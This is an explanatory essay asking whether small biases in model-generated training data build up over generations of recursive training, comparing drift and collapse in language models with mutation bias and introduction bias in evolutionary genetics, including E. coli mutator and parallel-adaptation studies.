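# Does a small bias in model-generated training data build up over generations? A comparison with mutation bias in evolution

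## Recursive training and the evolutionary comparison

Language models learn to write by predicting text, and developers now train new models on some text that older models generated. In recursive training, each model learns partly or wholly from the outputs of earlier models. A generation is one round in which a model produces text and the next model trains on it.

Suppose human writers use a certain phrase 10 times in every million words, and a model trained on their writing uses it 11 times. A second model trained on the first model's text may also use it 11 times, add its own excess and reach 12, or fall back towards 10. The difference would be hard to notice after one generation, but after twenty the phrase could be much more common than in human writing, or the excess could have disappeared. Evolutionary biologists face a similar question. Some errors in copying genes occur more often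 than others, and biologists have argued for a century about whether such a bias can steer evolution while natural selection is also at work.

Real phrases behave a little like the invented one. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, tracked the construction "it's not just X, it's Y", which models favour, on web pages published after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Its frequency rose from 0.87 to 2.36 per 10,000 words between early 2023 and early 2026. People publishing text from a single generation of models would produce this rise without any recursion, but the next generation then has slanted text to learn from.

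Estimates of how much such text exists differ mainly in what they count. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, estimated that about 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, up from roughly none before ChatGPT. The share is lower in a crawl of the web, which also picks up old pages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, put it at about 24% in August 2026 and rising by 8.1 percentage points a year. Bestvater and colleagues found only 10% for English-language pages in July 2026, but they counted the pages that one detector flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detectors' misses and false alarms. None of these figures is the share in an actual training set, because developers filter what they crawl. The share can be far higher in the later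 stages of training, which shape a model's behaviour as an assistant. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, cites documented cases in which over 98% of the data was synthetic (model-generated).

### The training loop

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, ran a simple example of a recursive training loop. The current model receives prompts of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and generates 50,000 continuations. The researchers either keep all of these or filter them, then fine-tune a model on the result (train an existing model further on a smaller body of text). The fine-tuned model generates the text for the next round. The loop runs for ten generations, and the researchers take measurements at each one.

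*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) models each generation's training set as a mixture of a share α of text from the newest model, a share β of the previous round's data, and a share γ of the original human text. If α is 1, each new training set consists entirely of text from the newest model. If γ is above zero, every generation gets some of its training text directly from the original human data.

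A third design keeps every earlier dataset and adds each new one. If the datasets are equal in size, human text falls to half of the total after one round and a third after two, but none of it is removed. Researchers disagree about how much protection this gives. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes one group that found errors level out even when each model trains on only a sample of the accumulated data, and another that argued the design only delays the damage.

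The builder also has to choose which model each round of training starts from. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) compared the two options in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. In "iterative regeneration", every round restarts from the same earlier checkpoint, a saved state of the model, and the latest model is used only to generate training text. In "recursive contamination", training continues from the latest model. In the first design, each generation influences the next only through the text it generates, which is why Guo and colleagues chose it. In the second, each generation also influences the next through the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so text can affect later models long after the builder has discarded it.

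The training data and the starting model can be chosen independently. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), for example, describes a pipeline that keeps all earlier data but restarts from the same base model each time.

In the laboratory, each restart from the fixed base model also brings back the influence of the fixed body of text that model learned from. This influence may be missing elsewhere, since a developer who trains a new model from scratch on a new crawl of the web has no fixed starting point.

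### Terms from population genetics

Population genetics studies how the genetic make-up of a population changes as its members reproduce. For example, 100 bacteria might each have one copy of a gene, with 30 carrying one version and 70 the other. Population geneticists would study how those two numbers change over many generations. Most of the field's basic terms have a counterpart in recursive training.

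| Term | In a living population | In recursive training |
|---|---|---|
| Variant (allele) | One version of a gene | One word, phrasing or habit among several alternatives |
| Mutation | A copying error that turns one variant into another, or into a new one | A learner's own departure from the text it trained on |
| Selection | Carriers of a variant leave more offspring because of it | Filters, rankings or tests that let some texts into the next training set and keep others out |
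| Random drift | Change by chance, because each generation is a finite sample of the last | Chance over- or under-representation in a finite batch of generated text |
| Fixation | One variant has replaced all the others | Every output uses the same form |
| Immigration | Newcomers from outside the population | Fresh human text |

In Gilestro's mapping, the population is the sample of text a model trains on, and the individuals are the separate items in that sample. The model corresponds to the mechanism of reproduction rather than to an organism, because it trains on one population of text and generates the next.

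### The baseline without a bias

The Wright–Fisher model, the standard starting point in population genetics, leaves out mutation and selection. As *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) describes it, each generation consists entirely of random draws from the previous one, and in a finite population one variant eventually reaches fixation.

Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proved that resampling text can be exactly this process. The proof concerns the simplest possible language model, one that knows only how often each word occurs. In every generation the model rewrites a share α of the corpus and leaves the rest alone. If a word makes up a share μ of the corpus now, the untouched part contains it at rate μ on average. The rewritten part does too, because the model draws each new word at its current frequency. The expected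 share in the next generation is therefore

(1 − α)μ + αμ = μ.

When α is 1, the process is the Wright–Fisher model itself.

A word's count can change from one round to the next even when its expected count does not. If a model rewrites all of a 1,000-word corpus in which one word occurs 30 times, the new corpus will contain that word 30 times on average, but any count between about 25 and 35 would be ordinary. If the count is 26, the model then learns from a corpus with 26 occurrences, and the average for the following round is also 26. The count has no tendency to return to 30 or to fall further.

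Rare words are at risk because a model of this kind gives no probability to words missing from its training data, so a word that disappears from the corpus cannot return. If a word occurs once and the model rewrites the whole corpus, the word has about a 37% chance of disappearing. By Riis's formula, rewriting only a quarter of the corpus per round cuts the risk to about 19% per round, but this only delays the outcome. A word that fills k of the M places in a corpus will eventually take over the entire corpus with probability k/M and vanish with probability 1 − k/M, whatever the value of α.

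Riis also ran the loop on the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, with a model that predicts each word from the two before it. After 12 complete rewritings, between 41% and 47% of the original vocabulary survived. When the model replaced only a quarter of the text each time, more than 80% survived.

Riis does not claim that modern language models obey these equations, and Gilestro measured how far several small neural networks depart from them. Two text-like sequence generators assigned some probability to items they had never seen, and so lost variety more slowly than random drift predicts. An image generator concentrated on its most common outputs and lost variety faster. Gilestro describes a real learner as behaving like the Wright–Fisher model plus a bias whose sign and size can be measured. Assigning probability to unseen items resembles mutation. Favouring outputs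 that are already common is harder to classify but closer to selection, so a learner's bias corresponds only partly to mutation in biology.

Recursive training is best known for model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024 as a degenerative process in which models represent reality less accurately because they learn from polluted data. In early collapse, a model loses the rare parts of the original distribution. In late collapse, its outputs shrink to a narrow range that barely resembles the original. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, over successive generations of its own text. When they kept none of the original text, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose by 20 to 28 points from a starting value of 34. The damage was minor when they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round. *Demystifying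 Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) narrows the warning, reporting that one round of large-scale training on rephrased synthetic text mixed with natural text need not hurt performance.

Shumailov and colleagues derived the same end state as Riis for a learner that copies frequencies perfectly. The chain ends with a single form, and each form's chance of being the survivor equals its share of the original text. Common forms are more likely to survive only because they start with a larger share. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats the general case similarly, as a random walk of the model's estimated parameters.

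Collapse of this kind differs from directional change, in which a trait moves the same way in each generation. Running the same chain many times with different random seeds can distinguish the two. Under random drift alone, the phrase from the opening example would become more common in some runs and rarer in others, with no change on average, whereas a bias would tend to move it the same way in every run. The test can mislead when the trait measures variety itself, such as vocabulary size, because such a trait will shrink in every run even if the learner has no bias.

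Random drift and bias also respond differently to corpus size. In a corpus of a billion words, a phrase with a rate of 10 per million occurs 10,000 times. If the occurrences are independent, chance moves that count by about 100 in a generation, or 1%. A learner that overuses the phrase by 10% adds 1,000 occurrences. In a larger corpus, the chance variation is proportionally smaller, but the bias is still 10%. Random drift is therefore a poor explanation for any steady change in the frequency of common phrases in large training sets, and mainly affects rare words and rare facts.

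### Four possible outcomes

The possible effects of a bias are easier to compare using the deviation d, which is how far a generation's outputs are from the original human text on the trait in question. In the opening example, d is 1 for the first model because it uses the phrase 11 times per million words, while people use it 10 times.

Whether a bias builds up depends partly on whether it enters once or repeatedly. An inherited deviation is present at the start of the chain, and later models only pass it on. The copying process adds a recurrent bias, b, in every generation. One of the error types that Shumailov and colleagues list can produce an inherited deviation. If a model can represent only a single bell curve and the data form two, the first fit is badly wrong. Without other sources of error, later generations reproduce that single curve, and the mistake does not grow.

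Something may also pull the outputs back, such as fresh human text or a restart from the base model. The restoring rate, λ, is the share of the accumulated deviation that this pull removes in each generation. In the simplest case the deviation then follows

d(next) = (1 − λ) × d(now) + b.

If b is above zero and there is no pull, the deviation grows by the same amount each generation, which is accumulation. If there is also a pull, the deviation rises until each generation removes as much as it adds, then levels off. If there is an inherited deviation but no recurrent bias, the pull makes the deviation decay, and without a pull it stays the same. Compounding follows a different rule, in which each increase is proportional to the existing deviation. The table shows extra uses per million words of the phrase from the opening example. It uses b = 1 for accumulation and levelling off, λ = 1/2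 for levelling off and decay, and growth of one half per generation for compounding.

| Outcome | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.4 | 38 |
| Accumulation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Levelling off | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.9 | 2 |
| Decay | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | almost 0 |

Experimenters sometimes use broader categories. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, sort their results into amplification, maintenance and decay. They count a run as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the trait's score is at least 15 points above the first trained model's, on a scale of about 100 points. That would include both a run that rises 20 points and then levels off and a run that keeps rising. A study that stops after two generations also can't distinguish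 compounding from levelling off, because the two give identical numbers in the table until the third generation.

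## How evolutionary theory says a mutation bias can set a direction

Around 1930 Ronald Fisher and J. B. S. Haldane, two founders of population genetics, calculated what happens when mutation favours one variant of a gene and selection favours another. They had in mind theories such as orthogenesis, which held that living things tend to vary in certain directions and that evolution follows those directions. Their calculations seemed to rule this out because mutation was far too weak to overcome selection, and later biologists repeated the argument for decades. Stoltzfus (2018) traces this history in *Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause* and argues that the calculation covers only evolution from variants that already exist.

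### Mutation as a weak pressure

Suppose every individual in a large population carries one copy of a gene. Mutation turns the standard variant into a mutant variant at a rate u per generation. Carriers of the mutant leave fewer offspring by a fraction s, called the selection coefficient. If s is 0.01, they leave 99 offspring for every 100 that others leave.

If the mutant makes up a share f of the population, mutation adds u(1 − f) to that share, since it can convert only the individuals that still have the standard variant. Selection removes about s × f(1 − f). The share stops changing when the two amounts are equal:

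u(1 − f) = s × f(1 − f), which gives f = u/s.

If the mutation rate u is one in 100,000 and the selection coefficient s against the mutant is 0.01, the mutant settles at one individual in 1,000. A bias that made this mutation ten times as frequent would raise that to one in 100. The mutant would take over only if u were as large as s, which would require a thousandfold increase. Fisher wrote that mutation could dominate a trend only at "mutation rates immensely greater than those which are known to occur".

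The argument is powerful because it doesn't depend on facts about any particular trait. Any internal tendency a biologist proposes has to act through mutation, and mutation rates are tiny compared with ordinary selection coefficients.

Mutation can do more when selection is absent. Let v be the rate at which the mutant changes back into the standard variant. The mutant's share in the next generation is then

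f(next) = (1 − u − v) × f(now) + u,

and it settles at u/(u + v). Take u = 0.01 and v = 0.001, which are far above real mutation rates but easy to follow. The mutant settles at 91%. The gap between its current share and 91% shrinks by 1.1% per generation, so it halves in about 63 generations. A mutant that starts at zero reaches 45% after 63 generations and 68% after 126.

This is the levelling-off rule from the previous section, with a recurrent bias b = u and a restoring rate λ = u + v. The restoring pull comes from mutation itself, because as the mutant becomes more common, fewer standard copies remain to convert and more mutant copies can change back. A constant mutation bias therefore makes the mutant's frequency level off, even if nothing else opposes it.

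If u stays at 0.01 and selection gives the mutant a 5% disadvantage (s = 0.05), the mutant's share settles at u/s, or 20%, compared with 91% without selection. This calculation sets v to zero, which can only help the mutant. In each generation, selection lowers the share from 20% to about 19.2%, and mutation then converts 1% of the remaining 80.8%, which restores the lost 0.8 points.

Mutation pressure is also very slow at realistic rates. If u is one in 100,000 and v is one in a million, the final level without selection is still 91%, but the gap to that level takes about 63,000 generations to halve. Stoltzfus considers this too slow to explain much, even without selection.

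A finite population can reach the same ratio in another way. Kaj, Mugal and Müller (2023), in *A Wright-Fisher graph model and the impact of directional selection*, describe a population in which mutations are so rare that it usually contains only one variant and occasionally switches to another. Their equations imply that, with two possible variants and no selection, the mutant is the only variant present for a fraction u/(u + v) of the time that the population has just one. Selection against the mutant multiplies the ratio of time spent in the two states by the ratio of two fixation probabilities. A fixation probability is the chance that a single new copy eventually replaces all others. In a population of 1,000 with s = 0.01, the ratio of fixation probabilities favours the standard variant by nearly 500 million to one. Even a very large mutation bias could not make up for that, so Fisher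 and Haldane's conclusion holds for a variant that is worse than the one it would replace.

### When both variants are new

Yampolsky and Stoltzfus (2001), in *Bias in the Introduction of Variation as an Orienting Factor in Evolution*, objected that the classic argument assumes the relevant variants are already present. Selection can make an existing variant more or less common, but only mutation can raise a variant's share from zero to 1/N, where N is the population size. In Stoltzfus's example, a variant gains six carriers in a population of 1,000. Selection or random drift could explain a rise from 500 to 506, but a rise from 0 to 6 needs a mutation first.

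The distinction matters when a population could improve in more than one way and none of the improvements has appeared yet. Yampolsky and Stoltzfus built the simplest model of this situation. The population starts with a single genetic type, and two beneficial mutations are possible, one that occurs more often and one that gives a larger advantage. The researchers record which of the two the population ends up with.

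The model uses two ratios. B is the mutation bias, the rate of the more frequent mutation divided by the rate of the fitter one. K is the selective bias, the advantage of the fitter mutation divided by that of the more frequent one. The table shows an example with B = 4 and K = 2 in a population of 1,000.

| | More frequent mutation | Fitter mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation rate per individual | 10 per million | 2.5 per million |
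| A new copy appears | every 100 generations | every 400 generations |
| Advantage (s) | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Chance that a new copy takes over | 2% | 4% |
| Average wait for a copy that takes over | 5,000 generations | 10,000 generations |

Most new copies disappear by chance even when they are beneficial, because each starts in a single individual. For a small advantage s, the fixation probability is about 2s, a result due to Haldane. New copies appear at a rate Nu, so copies that go on to take over appear at a rate of about Nu × 2s. The odds that the more frequent mutation takes over first are therefore

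(N × u₂ × 2s₂) / (N × u₁ × 2s₁) = (u₂/u₁) × (s₂/s₁) = B/K,

where 2 marks the more frequent mutation and 1 the fitter one. In the example, the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of the less fit outcome. McCandlish and Stoltzfus, who reviewed models of this type, call them origin-fixation models because they multiply the rate at which mutations originate by the probability of fixation.

Stoltzfus and Yampolsky (2009) call the mechanism "first come, first served" in *Climbing Mount Probable*. The first beneficial mutation to appear is B times as likely to be of the more frequent kind as of the less frequent kind. If chance removes it, the same odds apply to the next one. The fitter mutation is more likely to survive once it appears, but the other kind may already have spread through the population by then.

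An introduction bias can arise without any bias in the chemistry of mutation. Stoltzfus gives an example from the genetic code, in which three-letter DNA sequences stand for amino acids, the units of proteins. From one sequence for aspartate, two single-letter changes produce glutamate and only one produces valine. Glutamate therefore appears twice as often as valine even if all single-letter changes are equally frequent.

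The formula is exact only when new mutations are very rare, so the researchers also simulated the model. They set the advantages at 0.02 and 0.01, varied B from 1 to 1,000 and N from 100 to a million, and ran each combination hundreds of times. At every population size, the more frequent mutation won more often as B increased. The ratio of outcomes was close to B/K with 100 or 1,000 individuals, but departed from the formula in larger populations. Stoltzfus and Yampolsky added a population of ten, where random drift outweighs such small advantages, and there the ratio was B.

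A mutation bias can still have an effect in a population of a million, where the more frequent mutation appears about ten times per generation. When B is 1,000, the fitter mutation appears only about once in 100 generations, and most copies of it are then lost, so the more frequent mutation has time to spread.

### Why stronger selection does not remove the effect

In Stoltzfus's test, stronger selection did not reduce the influence of mutation, which it should have done if the two were opposing forces. Varying the larger advantage from 0.001 to 0.2 while keeping K at 2 did not change the ratio of outcomes. Multiplying both advantages by ten makes each mutation about ten times as likely to take over, and the increase cancels out of the ratio.

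Selection still matters in this model through K, which measures how strongly selection favors one improvement over the other. If the fitter mutation's advantage doubles and the other's stays the same, the odds of the less fit mutation winning fall by half. The simulation shows only that when a population is under strong selection to change, the outcome can still depend on which change appears first.

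Lower mutation rates do not remove the effect either. With K = 2 and B = 64, the ratio of outcomes approached 32 as Stoltzfus reduced both mutation rates together. An introduction bias depends on the ratio of the two mutation rates and has its strongest effect when both are low. Under mutation pressure, by contrast, halving the mutation rate halves the disfavoured variant's share. In the limit of very rare mutations, doubling a variant's mutation rate changes the odds exactly as much as doubling its fixation probability.

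That equality applies when two beneficial mutations compete to be first, not when a harmful mutation would have to replace a better variant, which is the case Fisher and Haldane analysed. Their result is therefore compatible with the B/K formula, and the dispute is over which situation is more common in evolution.

### The conveyor and the buffet

Stoltzfus compares the two situations to two kinds of self-service restaurant. At a sushi conveyor, dishes pass one at a time and the customer takes or refuses each. If salmon comes round five times as often as tuna, a customer who prefers tuna may still eat more salmon, because the two rarely appear side by side. At a buffet with five apple pies and one cherry pie, a customer who prefers cherry takes a slice of cherry. The proportions make no difference as long as there is some cherry pie.

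In the conveyor regime, evolution depends on new variants, which spread or are lost as they appear, whereas in the buffet regime the variants that matter are already present and compete directly under selection.

Very little existing variation is enough to move a population from one regime to the other. Stoltzfus and Yampolsky repeated the simulation in a population of 10,000, with each beneficial variant starting at 0.5%, or 50 individuals. The mutation bias then had essentially no effect, even when B was very large.

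Once both variants are present, selection changes their relative numbers much faster than new mutations do. At a mutation rate of ten per million, the more frequent mutation adds one new copy every ten generations, so doubling an initial 50 copies by mutation alone would take about 500 generations. In that time, the difference between advantages of 0.02 and 0.01 multiplies the ratio of the fitter variant to its rival by nearly 140. If both variants survive the risky early period when they are rare, the fitter one almost always wins. In the conveyor regime, the same fitness difference only doubles the fitter variant's odds of winning.

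The architects of the Modern Synthesis, the mid-century union of genetics with Darwin's theory, believed that evolution normally draws on variation already present in a population. Their evidence included an experiment by the American geneticist William Castle, who used selection to turn the coats of mottled rats almost entirely black or almost entirely white in fewer than 20 generations. That was too fast for new mutations to have contributed much, so selection must have been combining variants that the rats already carried. If wild populations hold similar variation, evolution seldom has to wait for a new mutation. Many theorists therefore left mutation out of their models. One 1977 treatment of the mathematics of population genetics contains hundreds of equations but no term for mutation.

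Real populations can lie between the two regimes, with several beneficial mutations spreading at once. The more frequent mutations still tend to appear earlier, but a fitter one that appears later may overtake them. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* (Cano, Gitschlag and colleagues, 2023) describes simulations that measured this transition with a statistic called β, which equals 1 when mutation bias has a proportional effect on which changes evolve and 0 when it has no effect. β was close to 1 when mutations appeared about once in 10,000 generations across the whole population. It fell towards 0 as mutations became more frequent, with most of the fall occurring between one mutation per 100 generations and one per generation.

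Cano and Payne (2020), in *Mutation bias interacts with composition bias to influence adaptive evolution*, call the high end of mutation supply "pick-the-winner". The model can be solved analytically only at its two extremes, so what is known about the range between them comes from simulation.

### From one step to a trend

The Yampolsky–Stoltzfus model describes a single replacement. A trend requires many replacements in the same direction, and a bias that can determine one of them might not influence later ones.

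Biologists often picture evolution on a fitness landscape, where each location is a genetic sequence and the height is that sequence's fitness. Stoltzfus and Yampolsky imagine a blind robot climbing such a landscape by reaching for a handhold, then either pulling itself up or trying another. If its left arms are longer, it samples more handholds on the left and climbs up and to the left. On a smooth cone it spirals to the same summit as any other climber, but on a jagged mountain it tends to get stuck on a lower peak to the left of where it started.

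Stoltzfus (2006), in *Mutation-Biased Adaptation in a Protein NK Model*, simulated the evolution of a gene. Mutation in the model favoured two of DNA's four letters, G and C, over the other two, A and T, or the reverse. The simulation assigned fitness with an NK model, in which the effect of one amino acid depends on some of the others. Increasing these interactions makes the fitness landscape rougher. Each run began with a random sequence and accepted only beneficial changes until no single change could improve the protein, which typically took about 100 changes. Stoltzfus measured the balance between amino acids whose DNA codes are rich in G and C and those whose codes are rich in A and T.

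On a perfectly smooth landscape, the bias changed the early part of the path but not the final protein. On rough landscapes, the protein stopped at a local peak whose composition reflected the mutation bias. The rougher the landscape, the shorter the path and the larger the effect of the bias per step. A modest bias, of a size biologists infer for real genomes, shifted the composition substantially, even though every step was an improvement.

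On a smooth landscape, an early biased step leaves every remaining improvement available, and the population eventually makes them all, whatever the order. On a rough landscape, an early change can make a later improvement harmful, so the population can no longer reach some of the peaks it could have reached at the start. Once the population is on a local peak, selection works against leaving it, so the shift in composition would remain even if the mutation bias disappeared.

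Cano and Payne studied 746 landscapes built from laboratory measurements of how strongly proteins bind to short DNA sequences. They simulated evolution towards stronger binding and varied the balance between transitions and transversions, the two classes of single-letter mutation. In landscapes where the routes to the highest peak consisted mostly of transversions, populations had a 12% chance of reaching that peak under a strong bias towards transitions and a 31% chance under a strong bias towards transversions. A bias can therefore lead a population to a better or a worse result, depending on whether it favours the mutations those routes require. When many mutations were available at once, the bias no longer affected the chance of reaching the highest peak.

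A lasting mutation bias can also deplete the beneficial mutations in the class it favours. Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025), in *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, point out that beneficial mutations become rare as a population adapts, especially in that class. The population has sampled it most heavily and has already acquired many of its beneficial mutations.

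None of these models produces compounding, in which a larger deviation causes a larger next step. The mutation rates are fixed, so earlier replacements do not strengthen the bias. The deviation can accumulate over many steps, but on a finite landscape it stops growing when the population reaches a peak. For a mutation bias to compound, earlier changes would have to strengthen the bias or make further changes in the same direction more advantageous.

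### The objections of Svensson and Berger

Svensson and Berger (2019), in *The Role of Mutation Bias in Adaptive Evolution*, found little support for mutation bias as an independent force in adaptation. They accepted that it could interact with selection in small populations with little existing variation, but considered this fully consistent with standard theory. Stoltzfus responded in a series of blog posts, including *Reactionary fringe meets mutation-biased adaptation. 1. The empirical case* (2019).

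Svensson developed the objections in 2022, arguing that a bias in mutation can seldom "overpower selection". It would need frequent mutation, weak selection, a small population or an interaction between genes called reciprocal sign epistasis. In the case relevant here, each of two mutations helps on its own, but the second becomes harmful once the first is present. In Svensson's view, natural populations rarely meet these conditions because selection is often strong, mutation rates are low and existing variation is plentiful. Many of the models also follow only two genes, whereas most familiar traits, such as body size, depend on many.

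In their reply, *Misrepresenting biases in arrival*, Cano, Couce, Stoltzfus and three other researchers who work on mutation bias argued that most of these conditions were never part of the theory. The 2001 simulations had already found an effect with strong selection, low mutation rates and large populations. Random drift isn't needed to drive the replacements, because the mutations in the model are beneficial and spread by selection. Other models show the effect without any interaction between genes.

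They also rejected the phrase "overpower selection", writing, "Mutation samples from the possible, selection from the actual." Selection can favor a fitter variant only if that variant exists. If a less fit variant spreads before the fitter one appears, mutation has not overpowered selection, because selection had no fitter variant to favor.

Svensson and Cano and colleagues also disagree about the word "bias". Svensson uses it for differences in mutation rate between genes. Cano and colleagues reserve it for predictable differences in rate between kinds of mutation, because unevenness alone does not favour a particular direction. They also note that Svensson accepts theories in which populations diverge because different mutations happen to arrive first. They argue that if the order of arrival can matter when it is random, it can also matter when it is predictably skewed. This is hard to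 dispute, since both cases depend on a population responding to whichever mutation comes first.

The theory is less developed for traits that depend on many genes. Cano and colleagues cite models in which selection holds a single trait near an optimum while mutation tends to move it one way. The bias keeps the trait slightly off its optimum, which is more like levelling off than a trend. They also cite a less conventional model in which fitness depends mainly on other, hidden traits, and that model does produce a long-term trend.

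The reply answers most of the theoretical objections, because the simulations show an effect under several conditions that Svensson thought would prevent it. But its list of unwarranted restrictions omits a shortage of existing variation, which Svensson and Berger had also named. Cano and colleagues themselves call the classical reasoning "safe" when evolution only changes the frequencies of variants already present, and the simulations that started both variants at 0.5% support that. *Mutation bias and adaptation in bacteria*, a review, makes the same distinction. Existing variants compete on fitness, whereas mutation bias can be decisive when the first beneficial mutation takes over before a rival appears. The two sides therefore differ mainly over how often populations have to wait for new mutations, which only evidence from living organisms can settle.

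## What mutation bias has done in living organisms

Some strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* are a close biological match to a recurrent bias, because in every generation they make one kind of copying error far more often than any other. In DNA, the letter A normally pairs with T, and G with C. These strains have a defect in a gene called mutT, whose enzyme normally destroys a damaged form of G that can pair with the wrong letter. Without the enzyme, A–T pairs turn into G–C pairs at a much higher rate, while the reverse change stays rare. The percentage of G–C pairs, called the GC content, should therefore slowly rise. Edward Cox and Charles Yanofsky looked for this rise in a mutT strain, and in 1967 they reported that the ratios of its DNA letters had changed.

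### A slow trend in DNA composition

Sueoka (1993), in *Directional mutation pressure, mutator mutations, and dynamics of molecular evolution*, analysed what happens after a strain becomes a mutator (its mutation rate rises sharply). The composition of DNA not under selection levels off, as in the two-variant model, and by then mutations are much less frequent than at the start.

A mutT defect would eventually bring the neutral parts of *E. coli* DNA to more than 99% GC. The evidence comes from a mutation accumulation experiment, in which researchers repeatedly restart each population from one or a few cells, so that chance decides which mutations survive and selection hardly acts. In *Mutator genomes decay, despite sustained fitness gains, in a long-term experiment*, Couce, Caudwell and colleagues (2017) report that 99.5% of the mutations in lines with this type of defect turned A–T into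 C–G. Because *E. coli* DNA is about half GC to begin with, the formula u/(u + v) then gives a final level above 99%.

No laboratory experiment has come near that level. Couce and colleagues studied a long-running experiment in which 12 populations of *E. coli*, all from one ancestor, have grown on a little glucose for more than 60,000 generations. Six of them became mutators, two by developing the mutT type of defect and four by losing mismatch repair, a system that corrects wrongly paired letters. In the fastest-changing lines of the mutT type, GC content shifted at a rate of about 1% per 400,000 generations. At that rate, it would move by an eighth of 1% in 50,000 generations and take well over ten million to close half the distance to the final level. The theory predicts a plateau, but over any period people have observed, the change is indistinguishable from steady accumulation.

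These populations were under selection throughout, and their fitness kept rising. To find out how much selection had shaped their DNA, Couce and colleagues tested which factors best predicted where mutations would appear. Some factors reflected selection, such as whether a mutation altered a protein and how harmful the change was likely to be. Others reflected mutation, mainly the neighbouring DNA letters, which affect how easily a letter mutates. The table shows how much of the explained variation each group of factors accounted for.

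| Bacteria | Selection | Mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Two natural strains, separate for over 20 million years | 87% | 12% |
| Mutation accumulation lines | 2% | 98% |
| Long-term mutators, all genes | 3% | 97% |
| Long-term mutators, essential genes only | 14% | 86% |

By this measure, mutators that had adapted for tens of thousands of generations looked almost the same as lines in which selection had barely acted. This happened because bacteria in this experiment do not exchange DNA. When a beneficial mutation spreads, the rest of the genome it arose in spreads too, and in a mutator that genome carries many other mutations that are neutral or slightly harmful. Selection was strong, but it acted on whole genomes and did little to favor some of these other mutations over others. The shift in composition was therefore mostly non-adaptive, even though the populations were adapting.

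A trend of this kind can also stop because the bias itself stops. Mutators build up harmful mutations, and several of the long-term populations have already partly returned to a low mutation rate. *Mutation bias and GC content shape antimutator invasions* (Couce and Tenaillon, 2019) found that the damage a mutator's errors do to proteins depends on the type of mutator and on the GC content of the species. In the paper's simulations, these differences could cause order-of-magnitude changes in the fitness of variants that lower the mutation rate. Such a variant stops the bias but does not undo the changes already in the genome.

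### Which beneficial mutations evolve

The theory of introduction bias also predicts that a mutation bias will show up among the changes that selection favours. Couce, Rodríguez-Rojas and Blázquez tested this in 2015 by exposing 192 populations of *E. coli* to rising doses of the antibiotic cefotaxime. According to Cano and colleagues, some populations had normal DNA repair, some had the mutT defect, and some had a defect in the mutH gene that makes transitions more frequent. Transitions swap A with G or C with T, and all other single-letter changes are transversions. Most of the resistance mutations were in a single gene. The mutT populations tended to become resistant through changes from A–T to C–G, and the mutH populations through transitions.

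A mutator has more mutations than a normal strain and a different mix of them, so this experiment changed two things at once. Horton and colleagues found a cleaner test in *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that can evolve to move again after losing the ability. One strain did so through the same single-letter change more than 95% of the time, whereas another used mutations in a variety of genes. The researchers suspected that the first strain had a mutational hotspot, so they removed it from that strain and built it into the other, using only DNA changes that don't alter the protein. The second strain then began to rely on the single-letter change, while the first no longer did.

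MacLean and colleagues measured the effect of mutation bias without altering the mutation process. They grew 284 cultures of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* with the antibiotic rifampicin and found 35 different resistance mutations in one gene. They had mutation rates for 11 of these, which differed by a factor of 30, while the expected chance that a new copy would take over differed by less than a factor of two. The two most common mutations had intermediate fitness, and a mutation's frequency among the cultures rose roughly in proportion to its mutation rate. Mutation mattered so much here partly because all the resistant variants were such large improvements that selection barely favored one over another.

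Individual experiments might be unrepresentative, so *Mutational Biases Influence Parallel Adaptation* (Stoltzfus and McCandlish, 2017) compiled published cases in which the same amino acid change had evolved independently at least twice, with separate evidence that it was beneficial. Each DNA letter can undergo one transition and two transversions, so if mutation rates made no difference, transitions should be about half as common as transversions.

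In five laboratory systems, researchers counted 304 transitions and 85 transversions, about seven times the expected ratio of 1 to 2. Many of these were repeats, but counting each distinct change once still gave 43 to 20, about four times the expected ratio. Ten cases from nature, ranging from insecticide resistance to the haemoglobin of high-altitude birds, gave 132 to 99, or 28 to 27 when each distinct change was counted once. Both ratios are two to three times the expected one.

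Each total depends heavily on one system. A single experiment with the virus lambda supplied 223 of the 389 laboratory events, and HIV's adaptation to the drug ritonavir supplied 45 of the 231 natural ones. Without these two systems, the counts are 123 to 43 in the laboratory and 91 to 95 in nature, which are just under six times and about two times the expected ratio. Nine of the ten natural cases individually exceed the expected ratio, and the exception is herbicide resistance in grasses.

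Neutral changes wrongly classed as beneficial would also include an excess of transitions. Stoltzfus and McCandlish calculate that such errors would have to make up more than half of the distinct laboratory changes, and about a quarter of the natural ones, to produce the observed excess. This seems unlikely, at least for the laboratory cases. The excess could also arise if transitions tend to be better for the organism. Laboratory measurements show hardly any difference in fitness between transitions and transversions, but Stoltzfus and McCandlish concede that those measurements could miss a difference among rare beneficial mutations.

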